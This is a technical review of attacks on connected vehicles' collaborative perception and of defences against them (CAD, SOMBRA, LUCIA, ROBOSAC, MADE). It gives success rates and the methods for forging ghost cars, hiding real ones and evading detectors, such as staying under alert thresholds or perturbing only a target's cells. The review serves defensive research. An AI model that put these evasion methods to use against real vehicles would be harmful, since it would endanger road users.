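The success rates so far were measured by counting boxes in a simulator, but a false box does harm only if the victim's driving software acts on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running both their attacks, forged laser scans and altered feature maps, on recordings from three real cars at the MCity test site. In software only, the ghosts made the victim stop and the hidden cars led to collisions. The same paper proposes a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which vehicles share maps of free and occupied ground and check their detections against these maps.

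### Eight staged scenarios

The three connected cars were Lincoln MKZs, each with a 32-laser LiDAR, a satellite positioning unit and a radio for exchanging messages. In every scenario, one played the attacker, one the victim and one a benign vehicle, with one or two ordinary cars on the road around them. The researchers staged a right turn on green, a left turn across traffic, a right turn at a T-junction and a merge from a parking place. Each scenario had a spoofing version, meant to keep the victim stopped for as long as possible, and a removal version, meant to cause hard braking or a collision.

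Each of the eight recordings lasts five seconds and contains 50 frames. Zhang and colleagues applied the attacks to the recorded data, ran the victim's detector on the result, and used Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, to plan the victim's driving. They started with a detector that the OPV2V team had trained on its own dataset. The simulated LiDAR in that dataset has 64 lasers, so they altered the training data to resemble scans from the real sensor and trained the detector further.

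| Attack | Frames with the ghost | Frames with the car hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forged scans | 87% | 79% |
| Altered feature maps | 92% | 95% |

Both attacks produced the intended stop or collision in every scenario. The rates are close to those from the simulator, although they are calculated per frame rather than per case. Forged scans did worse at hiding cars, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the attacker's distance from the target.

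### A ghost at a right turn

In the right-turn scenario, the victim has a green light and the attacker is waiting on another road, more than 30 m away. The attacker can hardly forge an object directly in front of the victim at that range, so it fakes a moving car whose path crosses the victim's and relies on Apollo to follow the rules of the road. The fake car appeared in 38 of 50 frames (76%), and Apollo stopped the victim to give way to it.

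The attacker doesn't depend on its laser rays when it alters feature maps, so it placed a fake obstacle right in front of the victim. This ghost appeared in 46 of 50 frames (92%). The two percentages are for ghosts in different places, so they are not a reliable comparison of the attacks' strength.

The car stopped even though the first ghost was missing from 12 frames. Driving software usually tracks objects over several frames so that one missed detection doesn't erase a real car, and the same tracking probably keeps a flickering ghost from being dropped.

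### A hidden car at a merge

In the merging scenario, the victim is pulling out of a parking place while another car approaches from behind in the lane the victim is about to enter, so the victim should wait. The attacker, in a different lane, hides the approaching car.

Forged scans hid the car in the first 45 frames but failed in the last five, when it had moved further from the attacker. The victim therefore detected the car only in the final half second, which was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. Altered feature maps hid the car in 48 of 50 frames, with a similar outcome.

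The timing of the attack's failures mattered more here than their number. Forged scans hid the car in 90% of frames, and all five failures came after the victim had started to pull out. If they had come at the beginning, Apollo might have seen the car in time to wait. The success rate per frame would be the same in both cases, so it is only a rough guide to how dangerous an attack is.

### What emulation can show

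The recordings contain sensor noise, positioning errors and network delays that a simulator can only approximate. Earlier tests checked only the list of bounding boxes. Apollo is a complete driving system, so these tests also show that false data can pass through detection and planning and change what a car decides to do.

These tests don't show the attack working on a road, since no car at MCity braked for a fabricated object or hit anything. The recordings also don't change in response to Apollo's decisions. If Apollo brakes where the driver kept going, the next scan still comes from the place the car actually reached, and the other drivers behave as they did in the recording. The experiment therefore doesn't test what follows a sudden stop, such as whether the car behind manages to brake.

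The 400 frames also amount to eight trials rather than 400 independent tests, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. The researchers picked places where a mistake would be dangerous. Eight trials chosen this way can show that a collision is possible, but not how likely one is in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues note that their released code leaves out the real-world case studies, so other researchers can't easily repeat the trials.

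### How a vehicle maps free ground

CAD compares the final boxes with what the vehicles' lasers measured. It doesn't examine the scans or feature maps that vehicles share for detection, so the same check works for early, intermediate and late fusion.

Each vehicle first makes an occupancy map from its own scan. It uses a detailed road map to discard points off the road, then fits a plane to the ground and removes the points on it. CAD groups the remaining points that are close together into clusters and treats each cluster as one object. This step uses no data from other vehicles, so an attacker's messages can't corrupt the victim's map.

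The map divides the ground into three kinds of area:

- Occupied areas are the outlines of the clusters seen from above. Each outline is a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points.
- Free areas are those where the lasers demonstrably hit the ground. CAD splits the surroundings into 360 sectors of 1° and looks in each for neighbouring lasers that returned only ground points. It marks the stretch between them as free if no object point lies above it.
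- Everything else is unknown, including the ground behind obstacles and anything more than 50 m from the sensor.

An absence of points therefore never counts as free ground, and the road behind a truck stays unknown.

The vehicles scan at slightly different times, so their maps must be aligned before they are compared. If a car 2 m wide is travelling at 50 km/h, maps made 100 milliseconds apart by two honest vehicles would differ over about 2.8 m² of road in front of the car and the same area behind it. Each vehicle therefore tracks its clusters from one scan to the next and sends their estimated motion with the map. The receiver moves every occupied area to where it should be at the time of the receiver's latest scan, then removes any free ground that the area now covers.

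### Two comparisons

Let Oᵢ and Fᵢ be the occupied and free areas in vehicle i's map, with i = 0 for the vehicle doing the check. CAD first looks for ground that one vehicle calls occupied and another calls free:

K = all areas where some Oᵢ overlaps some Fⱼ.

It then merges the maps. The vehicle trusts its own map completely and accepts the others only where they don't conflict:

F = F₀ ∪ ( (F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_N) − K − O₀ ),

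O = O₀ ∪ ( (O₁ ∪ … ∪ O_N) − K − F₀ ).

Disputed ground that the vehicle can't see for itself becomes unknown. The second comparison sets the merged map against Y, the area covered by the detected boxes:

suspected spoofing = Y ∩ F,

suspected removal = O − Y.

A box on free ground suggests a ghost, and an occupied area without a box suggests a hidden object. (One sentence in the paper states the first rule backwards, but the formula and the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues both give this version.) CAD ignores any conflict whose area is below the threshold for that comparison.

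In an invented example, the attacker places a ghost 4 m long and 2 m wide behind a parked van, where the victim can't see the ground. A benign vehicle across the road marks 6 m² of the ghost's 8 m² as free and the rest as unknown. All thresholds are 2 m².

| Maps the victim receives | Conflict between maps | Free ground under the box | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from the benign vehicle | 0 m² | 0 m² | None |
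| Benign: free. Attacker: unknown | 0 m² | 6 m² | Spoofing |
| Benign: free. Attacker: occupied | 6 m² | 0 m² | Maps disagree |

In the last row, the attacker has falsified its map as well as its detection data. The victim still gets an alert, but the alert now shows only that one of the two vehicles is wrong about that place, not that the box is false.

To detect a removed object, CAD looks for occupied space that no box covers. If the benign vehicle's map shows a real car occupying 5 m² and no box covers any of it, the whole 5 m² counts as a conflict and CAD raises a removal alert.

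The thresholds allow for ordinary errors. Suppose the detector finds a real car of the same size but puts its box 0.5 m too far forward. The front of the box then covers 1 m² of free road, and 1 m² of the car is left outside the box at the back. Both areas are below 2 m², so CAD raises no alert. An attacker can therefore also move a real car's box slightly without triggering an alert.

### Why 91.5% doesn't appear in the results

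In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks in simulation with a false positive rate of 3%. The detailed results on Adv-OPV2V are lower:

| Attack | Attacks flagged | True positive rate, all maps | True positive rate, victim's map only | False positive rate, all maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost, forged scan | 83.8% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Hidden car, forged scan | 81.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 5.6% |
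| Ghost, altered features | 83.4% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Hidden car, altered features | 83.6% | 42.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Ghost, false object list | 80.8% | 84.8% | 78.1% | 2.7% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures may use different denominators. The second column divides the detections by all attempted attacks, including those that failed and probably left nothing to detect. Across the four attacks on early and intermediate fusion, the detection rates add up to 332.0 and the attack success rates to 362.6. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 91.6%, almost exactly the headline figure. This explanation assumes that CAD flagged only successful attacks. It is also uncertain because none of the detection rates corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 300, so the researchers may have counted frames. The 3% is close to the average of the last column, but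 one of the five attacks exceeds it.

On the same assumption, subtracting the detections from the successes gives the share of attempts that work and go unnoticed. This share is about 2% for ghosts from forged scans, 16% for cars hidden with altered features and 18% for false entries in an object list, a large difference that the average does not show.

The true positive rates for removal count every car that the detector missed anywhere in the frame, with or without an attack. Detectors often miss distant cars, and many of these are beyond the range of any occupancy map, so the low rates don't mean that CAD misses most hidden cars. The second column is the relevant one for the cars that the attacker set out to hide.

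Most of the false positives are boxes around real cars with an IoU below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues count these boxes as normal detections, so they treat an alarm about one as false even though the box is in the wrong place. Over 80% of the false alarms were about 60 m or more from any benign vehicle. This is odd because the maps are supposed to end at 50 m, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain it.

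Even a 2% false alarm rate may be high. If it applies to each of the about 20 labelled vehicles in an average frame, there would be a false alarm roughly every two or three frames, though a driver or planner could disregard those about distant objects.

The rates also depend on well-chosen thresholds. Zhang and colleagues varied the thresholds and reported results at the best setting. They don't mention choosing that setting on separate data. A carmaker would have to fix the thresholds before knowing what attacks and traffic the car will meet.

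### Smaller objects and imperfect data

For pedestrians and cyclists, the 2023 preprint by Zhang and colleagues prints what look like disastrous results, such as a false positive rate of 78.4% and a true positive rate of 14.5% for pedestrian ghosts. The published version repeats the wording, but the labels must be the wrong way round. The next sentence in both versions puts the false positive rates about 12 points higher than for cars with pedestrians and 4 points higher with cyclists, which fits only if the smaller numbers are the false positives:

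| Target | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ghost | 78.4% | 14.5% |
| Hidden pedestrian | 38.2% | 13.9% |
| Cyclist ghost | 81.7% | 6.5% |
| Hidden cyclist | 29.4% | 6.2% |

CAD does worse with small objects because it judges a conflict by its area. In the example above, a threshold of 2 m² would rule out any alert about a pedestrian, who covers well under 1 m². A threshold low enough to detect a pedestrian also produces alerts for small errors in the outlines of cars. Zhang and colleagues describe the true positive rates as stable, though the rate for hidden cyclists is 9 to 13 points lower than the rates for hidden cars.

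Timing errors matter more than position errors. When the researchers delayed half of all scans by 100 milliseconds and switched off the alignment step, the true positive rate was 35% for spoofing and 15% for removal, at a false positive rate below 5%. Alignment raised these to 60% and 40%. The paper calls this close to the result with perfect timing, which is true for removal but not for spoofing, where the rate with perfect timing was about 80%.

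Errors of up to 0.2 m in position and 0.2° in heading lowered the true positive rate by 3.1 points and raised the false positive rate by 0.2 points. The 2° heading error specified for OPV2V's positioning unit is ten times the largest heading error tested, and could put much of a distant car on ground that another vehicle has marked as free.

### Attackers who falsify their maps

An attacker that knows about CAD can also falsify its occupancy map. In the main tests, the attacker made a map that agreed with everyone else's and with the false boxes wherever possible. The first comparison therefore found nothing, and all the detections in the table came from comparing boxes with the benign vehicles' maps. A second attacker lowered the true positive rate by 5% on average because one fewer vehicle contributed an honest map.

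The attacker can instead contradict the benign maps everywhere, so that CAD discards as much of them as possible. Zhang and colleagues reply that this can't remove the victim's own map, and that any contradiction with that map immediately identifies the attacker. The column for the victim's map alone therefore gives a lower limit for the true positive rate under this strategy. This limit is 7 to 14 points below the rate with all maps, so the victim's own map is enough for most detections on this benchmark.

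That limit is an average over targets within 30 m of the victim, many of them in plain view. It offers no protection in a blind spot. At the right turn in MCity, the ghost was hidden from the victim, and only the benign car could see that the road was empty. If the attacker had marked the spot as occupied, the victim would have had only two conflicting reports to go on, as in the last row of the example. The paper suggests majority voting to identify attackers but acknowledges that this is of limited use unless most vehicles are benign. Here the vote would be tied, because the victim can't see the spot and the other two cars disagree.

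### Warning times and cost

On the MCity recordings, CAD had an average true positive rate of 85.3% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. At the right turn, the benign car's map exposed the ghost when it was 15 m from the victim. At the merge, CAD detected the attack from the victim's own laser points alone, because they formed a cluster to the victim's left with no box around it. It raised the alert 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

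The paper's main text gives the other warning times as at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking, but its appendix gives 1.5 seconds as the average. The two can't both be right if one alert came 2.1 seconds ahead, and if the appendix is correct, some warnings were shorter than 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 m in 1.5 seconds, and braking at 7 m/s² would stop it in about 14 m, so even a 1.5-second warning could be useful if the car acted on it immediately.

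The experiments don't include that reaction. Zhang and colleagues claim in the abstract that CAD significantly reduces the effects of attacks in real-world scenarios, but in the case studies they report only when the alerts came. They didn't feed the alerts back to Apollo to see whether it drove better. For a hidden car, the safe response is fairly clear, because the victim can treat the occupied area as an obstacle. A suspected ghost is harder to handle, because to avoid the unnecessary stop, the victim has to drive towards something its detector identifies as a car, relying on another vehicle's map. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CAD may detect an anomaly without being able to resolve it.

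CAD uses little bandwidth. A map has between 300 and 1,000 corner points and takes up about 10 KB, so sending ten a second uses 0.8 of the 27 megabits per second that Xu and colleagues assumed for a vehicle's broadcast. A map is still ten times the size of a typical list of boxes. The whole process takes 92 milliseconds on the in-vehicle computer, including about 10 for transmission and about 15 for the comparisons. Most of the rest goes into sorting and clustering the laser points. The process fits into a 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle, but not into the 50-millisecond cycle of a faster sensor.

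### Ground that nobody can vouch for

Detection depends on at least one benign vehicle seeing the place under attack. In the simulated scenes, which had three to five connected vehicles, the benign vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker is very unlikely to go unnoticed at a distance where it could endanger the victim.

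The conclusion is sound for the 10 m circle. If the percentages refer to the whole circle, the unknown area there averages 0.3 m², too small for a ghost car. Within 30 m, it averages about 124 m², and a car takes up only 8 m². Some of that area will be off the road or in strips too narrow for a car, but the attacker also receives the benign vehicles' maps, which mark the unknown areas, and can look for a gap that is large enough. The gaps would be larger on a road with fewer connected cars than in the simulator.

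## Hiding objects by exploiting attention weights

CAD checks the victim's detections after fusion. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) studies the fusion step, focusing on attention, which many recent systems use to weight each participant's features. It presents SOMBRA, an attack that hides objects by capturing most of that weight, and LUCIA, a defence that reduces the weight given to participants whose features differ from everyone else's. The abstract reports a 99% success rate for SOMBRA, which holds for two of the four fusion models tested.

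### How attention divides the weight

Attention works on each cell of the feature map separately. In a given cell, participant j's map contains a vector Xⱼ of C numbers, one per channel. The victim v computes a similarity score for every participant, including itself:

Sⱼ = (Xᵥ · Xⱼ) / √C.

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

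αⱼ = exp(Sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

The weights add up to 1, and the fused vector is the weighted sum of all the participants' vectors.

Suppose the victim, a benign vehicle and the attacker all have a score of 1 in some cell. Each then has a weight of one third. If the attacker raises its score to 4, its weight becomes e⁴ / (e⁴ + e + e), or about 0.91, which leaves 0.09 for the other two combined.

When the victim averages three maps, as in the earlier example, one false report of empty road only lowers a feature that marks a car from 1 to 0.67. If the false report gets an attention weight of 0.91, the feature drops to 0.09, and the victim almost ignores the honest maps, including its own.

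Raising the score takes only a small perturbation, because the score adds up contributions from every channel. If the attacker shifts each number by ε in the direction of the sign of the victim's own number, its score rises by

Δ = ε · Σ |Xᵥ,c| / √C,

where the sum runs over the channels c. With 384 channels and victim features of average size 1, a shift of 0.1 raises the score by about 2. In the example above, that would lift the attacker's weight from 0.33 to 0.78. The attacker can estimate the victim's features from the map the victim shared in the previous frame. The score is also just one number computed from hundreds, so the attacker has plenty of freedom left to make its vector look like empty road to the detector.

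Extra participants dilute the attacker's weight only slowly. If all N participants start with equal scores, the attacker's weight becomes

αₐ = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1).

The attacker only has to raise Δ from 3 to 6.2 to keep a weight of 0.91 as the group grows from 3 vehicles to 50. Wang and colleagues present this formula as an upper limit, but their derivation assumes roughly equal starting scores, so an attacker whose score starts above the others' can exceed that limit.

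### An objective that rewards attention

The earlier removal attack by Zhang and colleagues lowers the confidence scores of boxes that overlap the target. Its gradient also passes through the fusion network, so it could raise the attacker's weight by accident, but nothing in the objective rewards that. SOMBRA adds a separate term for the weight and minimises

L = L_removal − L_attention

(leaving out the constants that balance the two terms). L_attention is the attacker's weight averaged over every cell in the map. L_removal covers only the cells around the target:

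L_removal = −Σ (1 − p)^γ · log p,

where p is the probability that a cell contains no object. (The paper adds the two terms instead of subtracting one, although its text maximises the attention term and minimises the other.) With an exponent γ of 2, a cell where p is 0.1 contributes 1.87 to the sum and a cell where p is 0.9 contributes 0.001. The attack therefore concentrates on cells where the detector still expects an object.

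This objective needs only the target's approximate location. The earlier one needs the target's bounding box and provides no gradient when the attacker's own calculation produces no box there. For mass removal, which tries to hide all objects at once, SOMBRA extends the sum to all cells.

Wang and colleagues' attacker also needs less information about the other vehicles. Zhang and colleagues' attacker receives every participant's map from the previous frame, but Wang and colleagues point out that a benign vehicle may be a "hidden terminal", in radio range of the victim but not of the attacker. Their attacker receives only the victim's map and computes the perturbation without knowing which other vehicles are taking part. The computation took an average of 51 milliseconds per frame on a test vehicle's computer, about half a LiDAR cycle.

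### Success on four fusion models

The tests use the simulated OPV2V scenes and four fusion models with publicly available weights. AttFusion is the attention-based system that Xu and colleagues published with OPV2V. CoAlign corrects for errors in the vehicles' positions, Where2comm uses confidence maps to choose which features to share, and V2VAM is designed for unreliable radio links. In each frame, Wang and colleagues picked a random target, either in the victim's view or hidden from it. For comparison, they used the loss function from earlier removal attacks and supplied the true bounding boxes.

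| Fusion model | In view, earlier loss | In view, SOMBRA | Hidden, earlier loss | Hidden, SOMBRA | Average precision after SOMBRA, in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.3% | 99.6% | 45.4% | 98.8% | 0.90 |
| CoAlign | 1.1% | 99.1% | 2.9% | 98.4% | 0.89 |
| Where2comm | 2.6% | 78.2% | 8.0% | 77.8% | 0.20 |
| V2VAM | 99.8% | 97.4% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 0.81 |

The victim gets almost no protection from seeing the target with its own sensors, because its own features lose weight along with everyone else's. Compared with the average precision without an attack, which is between 0.91 and 0.93 at an IoU of 0.5, the attack on AttFusion and CoAlign removes one car and leaves the rest of the scene nearly intact. On Where2comm it also removes most of the other detections, which a victim could easily notice.

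The gap between the two methods comes partly from how the test defines success. An attack succeeds only if no box overlaps the target and the frame contains at most two false boxes. The earlier loss creates many false boxes elsewhere, so it can fail even when the target disappears. The detectors average about two false boxes a frame without any attack, so many normal frames should exceed the limit, yet 99% of the attacked frames on two models stay within it. The paper doesn't explain this.

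The table shows that the loss function from Zhang and colleagues' attack does badly on three of the models when the perturbation is small and the attacker receives data only from the victim. This doesn't mean the complete attack works only 15% of the time. The complete attack also uses a forged starting point and a looser limit on feature values, and it hid the chosen car in over 90% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The figure of "less than 1% perturbation strength" in Wang and colleagues' abstract is also a comparison with the earlier loss function, which needed over 100 times as much perturbation to approach similar removal rates.

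### Hiding everything, and fifty vehicles at a junction

For mass removal, the researchers added a second dataset, a simulated traffic jam in which 50 connected vehicles share feature maps at one junction. They acknowledge that current radio links couldn't carry that much data and use the scene as a stress test. The table gives the share of objects missing from the victim's detections:

| Fusion model | OPV2V, no attack | OPV2V, earlier loss | OPV2V, SOMBRA | Jam, no attack | Jam, earlier loss | Jam, SOMBRA |
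|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 3.5% | 0.2% | 100% | 39.9% | 56.9% | 99.3% |
| CoAlign | 2.3% | 2.1% | 100% | 11.0% | 59.4% | 100% |
| Where2comm | 3.7% | 21.9% | 94.3% | 24.6% | 28.3% | 71.0% |
| V2VAM | 3.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.8% | 97.5% | 100% |

This measure compares the number of boxes with the number of real objects, without checking that they match. The earlier loss can therefore appear to leave AttFusion with fewer missing objects than no attack, because its false boxes offset missing objects in the count. On OPV2V, SOMBRA left the victim with no boxes in over 99% of frames on every model except Where2comm, where it did so in 55%. The traffic jam test is much smaller, as its success rates are all consistent with a total of only 69 frames.

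V2VAM misses the fewest objects in the jam when nobody attacks, but it detects nothing under the SOMBRA attack. Wang and colleagues trace both results to an extra step that takes the largest value any participant reports for each feature and adds it to the fused map. This step preserves strong signals in a large group, whether they are real or false.

In small groups, most of SOMBRA's improvement over the earlier loss seems to come from its new removal term rather than its attention term. The researchers repeated the mass removal without the attention term, using two to five vehicles and a larger perturbation than in the main tests. On Where2comm with five vehicles, the share of frames with no boxes at all fell from nearly 100% to below 80%. But the attack still hid nearly every object on all four models, as the chart of missing objects runs only from 97% to 100%. The attention term matters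 more when many vehicles collaborate. Among 50 vehicles, an attacker without it received close to the average weight of one fiftieth. With it, the attacker kept over a quarter of the weight using a very small perturbation and over 90% using one ten times larger.

SOMBRA also seems to work on networks the attacker doesn't have. Perturbations computed on AttFusion, CoAlign or V2VAM left the victim with no boxes in over 99% of frames on each of the other models, while those computed on Where2comm did so in 52% to 53%. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the attention mechanism the models share, but this explanation is incomplete, because Tu and colleagues found that perturbations hardly transfer between separately trained networks, whose channels have different meanings. The success rate here depends almost entirely on the source network. A perturbation computed on AttFusion even works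 better against Where2comm than one computed on Where2comm itself, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

### How LUCIA reweights attention

LUCIA uses the feature maps that vehicles already exchange and needs no retraining. It works in four steps:

1. It shrinks each participant's map by averaging blocks of neighbouring cells, then normalises the result. The averaging reduces the effect of small positioning errors.
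2. For each pair of participants, it adds up the absolute differences between their shrunken maps, which gives their L1 distance. Participant i's total distance to all the others is dᵢ.
3. It converts the totals into trust scores between 0 and 1: Tᵢ = 1 − exp(dᵢ) / Σₖ exp(dₖ).
4. It multiplies each participant's similarity score by its trust before the softmax, multiplies the resulting weight by the same trust afterwards, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

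In the example with three vehicles, suppose the victim and the benign vehicle are at a distance of 1 from each other and 5 from the attacker. The total distances are 6 for the victim, 6 for the benign vehicle and 10 for the attacker, which give trust scores of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.04. The attacker's similarity score shrinks from 4 to 0.14, and after the second multiplication the attacker's weight falls from 0.91 to less than 0.01.

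The formula has a limitation that the paper doesn't discuss. The amounts subtracted from 1 in step 3 always add up to 1, so the total reduction in trust is the same however many participants are lying. With only two participants, both have the same total distance, so each gets a trust score of 0.5 regardless of which one is lying. Two attackers equally far from everyone else would also keep about 0.5 each. Wang and colleagues leave colluding attackers to future work, and *GLST* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that LUCIA does well against one attacker but degrades sharply against several.

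Even when every vehicle is honest, LUCIA has to assign some distrust, and most of it goes to the vehicle whose map differs most from the others. That vehicle may be the only one that can see behind a truck. Wang and colleagues accept that trust falls when fields of view overlap less, because they consider a very different message either alarming or less useful. But if only one vehicle can see a hidden car, its message is the most useful one for detecting that car. None of the paper's results tables gives LUCIA's accuracy without an attack, so they don't show how much this distrust reduces accuracy in ordinary traffic.

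### What LUCIA recovers

The paper compares LUCIA with ROBOSAC, a 2023 defence that fuses randomly chosen groups of participants until the result agrees well enough with the victim's own detections. Under SOMBRA's targeted attack, the victim still detected the target in these shares of frames:

| Fusion model | In view, ROBOSAC | In view, LUCIA | Hidden, ROBOSAC | Hidden, LUCIA | In view, LUCIA, attacker copies the victim's map |
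|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 3.7% | 94.0% | 1.5% | 52.8% | 86.7% |
| CoAlign | 3.2% | 94.9% | 1.5% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Where2comm | 81.7% | 94.7% | 41.2% | 71.9% | 90.4% |
| V2VAM | 7.1% | 85.9% | 2.4% | 37.7% | 55.7% |

The paper doesn't specify which targets the last column covers, but the figures are close to those for targets in view. The 94.93% in the abstract is the best result for targets in view. LUCIA recovers targets out of view far less often. This is partly unavoidable, because if the attacker was the only other vehicle that could see a car, no defence can recover the car by ignoring the attacker.

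Average precision with LUCIA was between 0.82 and 0.85 against targeted removal, mass removal and an untargeted attack. This consistency suggests that LUCIA simply excludes the attacker each time, so the victim also loses any honest data in the attacker's map. With LUCIA, 5% to 8% of objects were missing under mass removal on three of the models and 19% on V2VAM, where ROBOSAC did better with 13%. LUCIA added about 1 millisecond per frame, compared with 300 to 1,000 for ROBOSAC.

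Wang and colleagues also report that LUCIA gave the attacker a trust score of 0 and every benign vehicle a score of 1 in all these tests. These scores conflict with the published formula for frames that have only two connected vehicles, and OPV2V includes some such frames.

The attacker in the last column knows about LUCIA. It replaces its own map with an exact copy of the victim's current map, then adds a very small perturbation. A real attacker could not obtain that map in time. The paper claims success rates above 90% against such an attacker, but the rate reaches that level only on Where2comm. On V2VAM, the attacker's mass removal hid 52% of objects and cut average precision to 0.42. On AttFusion, the attacker's trust score stayed below 0.001 despite the copying.

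That last result probably depends on which cells are perturbed. SOMBRA's attention term covers every cell, so even an attack on a single car changes the whole map, and many tiny changes add up to a large distance. But attention is computed cell by cell, and to hide one car an attacker mainly needs a high attention weight in that car's cells. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who perturbs only those cells.

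### A small change in a large map

Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a distance computed over the whole feature map can't detect a small local change. In their tests, the attack shifts a real car by about a metre, which changes about 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 cells.

Suppose each cell holds one number and two honest maps differ by an average of 0.1 per cell, so that the distance between them is 14,000. An attacker who changes 50 cells by 2 each adds at most 100 to that distance, or 0.7%, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between viewpoints. An attacker who changes every cell by 0.1 can add up to 14,000, doubling the distance. If only the 50 cells are compared, the honest difference is 5, so the 100 added by the local attack would stand out.

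On AttFusion, the attack lowered the average trust score only from 0.509 to 0.494, which hardly affects the attention weights. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal cases, LUCIA detected 6.5% to 10.3% of attacks across the fusion models and datasets, barely better than chance. When Zhang and colleagues computed the distances only within the object's box, they detected 80.5% to 99.3% of attacks.

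These results are a limited test of LUCIA because Zhang and colleagues used their own version, which measures each participant's distance to the victim instead of to all the others, and tested it on shifted cars rather than hidden ones. The dilution argument doesn't depend on either choice, though, and LUCIA's first step may dilute a local change further, since it averages blocks of cells before measuring any distance.

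The closest thing to a reply is *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, from October 2026. Two of LUCIA's designers, Chenyi Wang and Ming Li, wrote it with Yutong Liu and Qingzhao Zhang, the lead author of the criticism. Their method keeps a separate trust record for each vehicle's reports about each suspicious object, so that accurate data about the rest of the scene can't offset a false report. They don't defend the whole-map distance. The method's detection rate was up to 67 percentage points higher than LUCIA's, with fewer false alarms, against ghosts made with Zhang and colleagues' earlier feature attack, which changes only the cells around its target.

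Greater sensitivity to local differences also creates a weakness. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (May 2026), the same four researchers, Liu, Wang and colleagues, placed specially shaped objects on the road that most vehicles detect but one honest vehicle misses. They found that the sensitivity that lets a defence catch subtle fabrication also lets an attacker turn the defence against that honest vehicle without sending any false data.

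## Deciding which participants to believe

LUCIA lowers the weight of a participant whose features look unusual. Other defences try to identify and exclude the dishonest participant. To do this, the victim has to compare each participant's data with a reference it trusts more. Since 2023, researchers have tried using the victim's own view, its previous frame and the other participants' reports as the reference, and each fails in a different situation.

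### Drawing groups until one agrees

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2023) introduces ROBOSAC, which checks other participants against the victim's own view. It adapts RANSAC, a standard method for fitting a model to data that contain outliers. The victim first runs the detector on its own feature map. It then merges in the maps of a random group of participants and runs the detector again. If the two lists of boxes are similar enough, it accepts the group's result. Otherwise it tries another group, and if it runs out of attempts, it drives on its own view alone.

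Suppose there are five other participants and one of them is dishonest. There are ten possible groups of three, and four of them leave the attacker out, so a random group is clean with probability 0.4. The chance of finding at least one clean group in N independent draws is

P = 1 − 0.6ᴺ.

Nine draws give just under 99% and ten give 99.4%.

Li and colleagues use a slightly different formula. For an attacker share η and a group of size s, they set the number of draws at

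N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − (1 − η)ˢ), rounded up.

This formula treats every pick as independent, as if the same participant could join a group twice. In the example, it puts the chance of a clean group at 0.8³, or 0.512, and the number of draws needed at seven. Seven draws actually find a clean group 97.2% of the time. The error grows if the victim wants a group of all four honest participants. The formula then puts the number of draws at nine, but only one of the five possible groups of four is clean, so nine draws find it 87% of the time.

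Random drawing also wastes effort by repeating groups. Six of the ten groups of three contain the attacker, so a victim that never repeated a group would find a clean one within seven draws. Checking the five participants one at a time would take five checks. Li and colleagues reject this approach because it does not scale to large teams, but it would often take fewer checks in groups as small as those in OPV2V.

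The formula also requires the victim to know the share of attackers. If the victim doesn't know it, ROBOSAC starts with a group of all participants and tries smaller groups after each failure. Even when four participants are honest, a group of four may fail because it happens to include an attacker, so the method keeps returning to larger groups until it has tried them often enough.

### Where honest help looks like an attack

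Collaboration is useful because it reveals cars hidden from the victim, so a rule that rewards agreement with the victim's own view penalises the most useful contributions. One way to measure agreement is Jaccard similarity, the number of boxes that match between two lists divided by the number of distinct boxes across both lists. In the first four rows of this invented example, the victim detects eight cars by itself. In the last row, a truck blocks its view and it detects only two.

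| What the group contributes | Matching boxes | Distinct boxes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data, revealing four hidden cars | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| One ghost | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| One real car hidden | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Fifty ghosts | 8 | 58 | 0.14 |
| Honest data, revealing eight cars behind the truck | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.3 rejects the fifty ghosts, but it also accepts the single ghost and rejects the honest group in the last row. No threshold fixes this, because any value strict enough to reject the single ghost also rejects both honest groups.

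In published tests, ROBOSAC helped against an untargeted attack but rarely caught a targeted one. When one attacker used untargeted PGD in *GLST*'s tests, ROBOSAC raised average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.04 to 0.74. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* tested ROBOSAC against Zhang and colleagues' targeted feature attack, with an agreement threshold of 0.3. ROBOSAC rejected the attacker in 3.9% of attempts to hide a car and 1.9% of attempts to add one. It rejected honest participants at almost the same rates, 3.5% and 1.9%, so its rejections were almost useless for identifying the attacker.

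Each draw also needs another round of fusion and detection, which helps explain why ROBOSAC was much slower than LUCIA in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Inspecting one participant at a time

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the victim's own view as the reference but applies two tests to each participant separately. It leaves CAD out of its comparisons because CAD requires vehicles to share extra maps.

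The first test compares the boxes that the victim finds alone with those it finds after adding one participant's features. It pairs the boxes so that the total loss is as small as possible. If a box's confidence score changes from p to p′, the pair's loss is

ℓ = max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − IoU).

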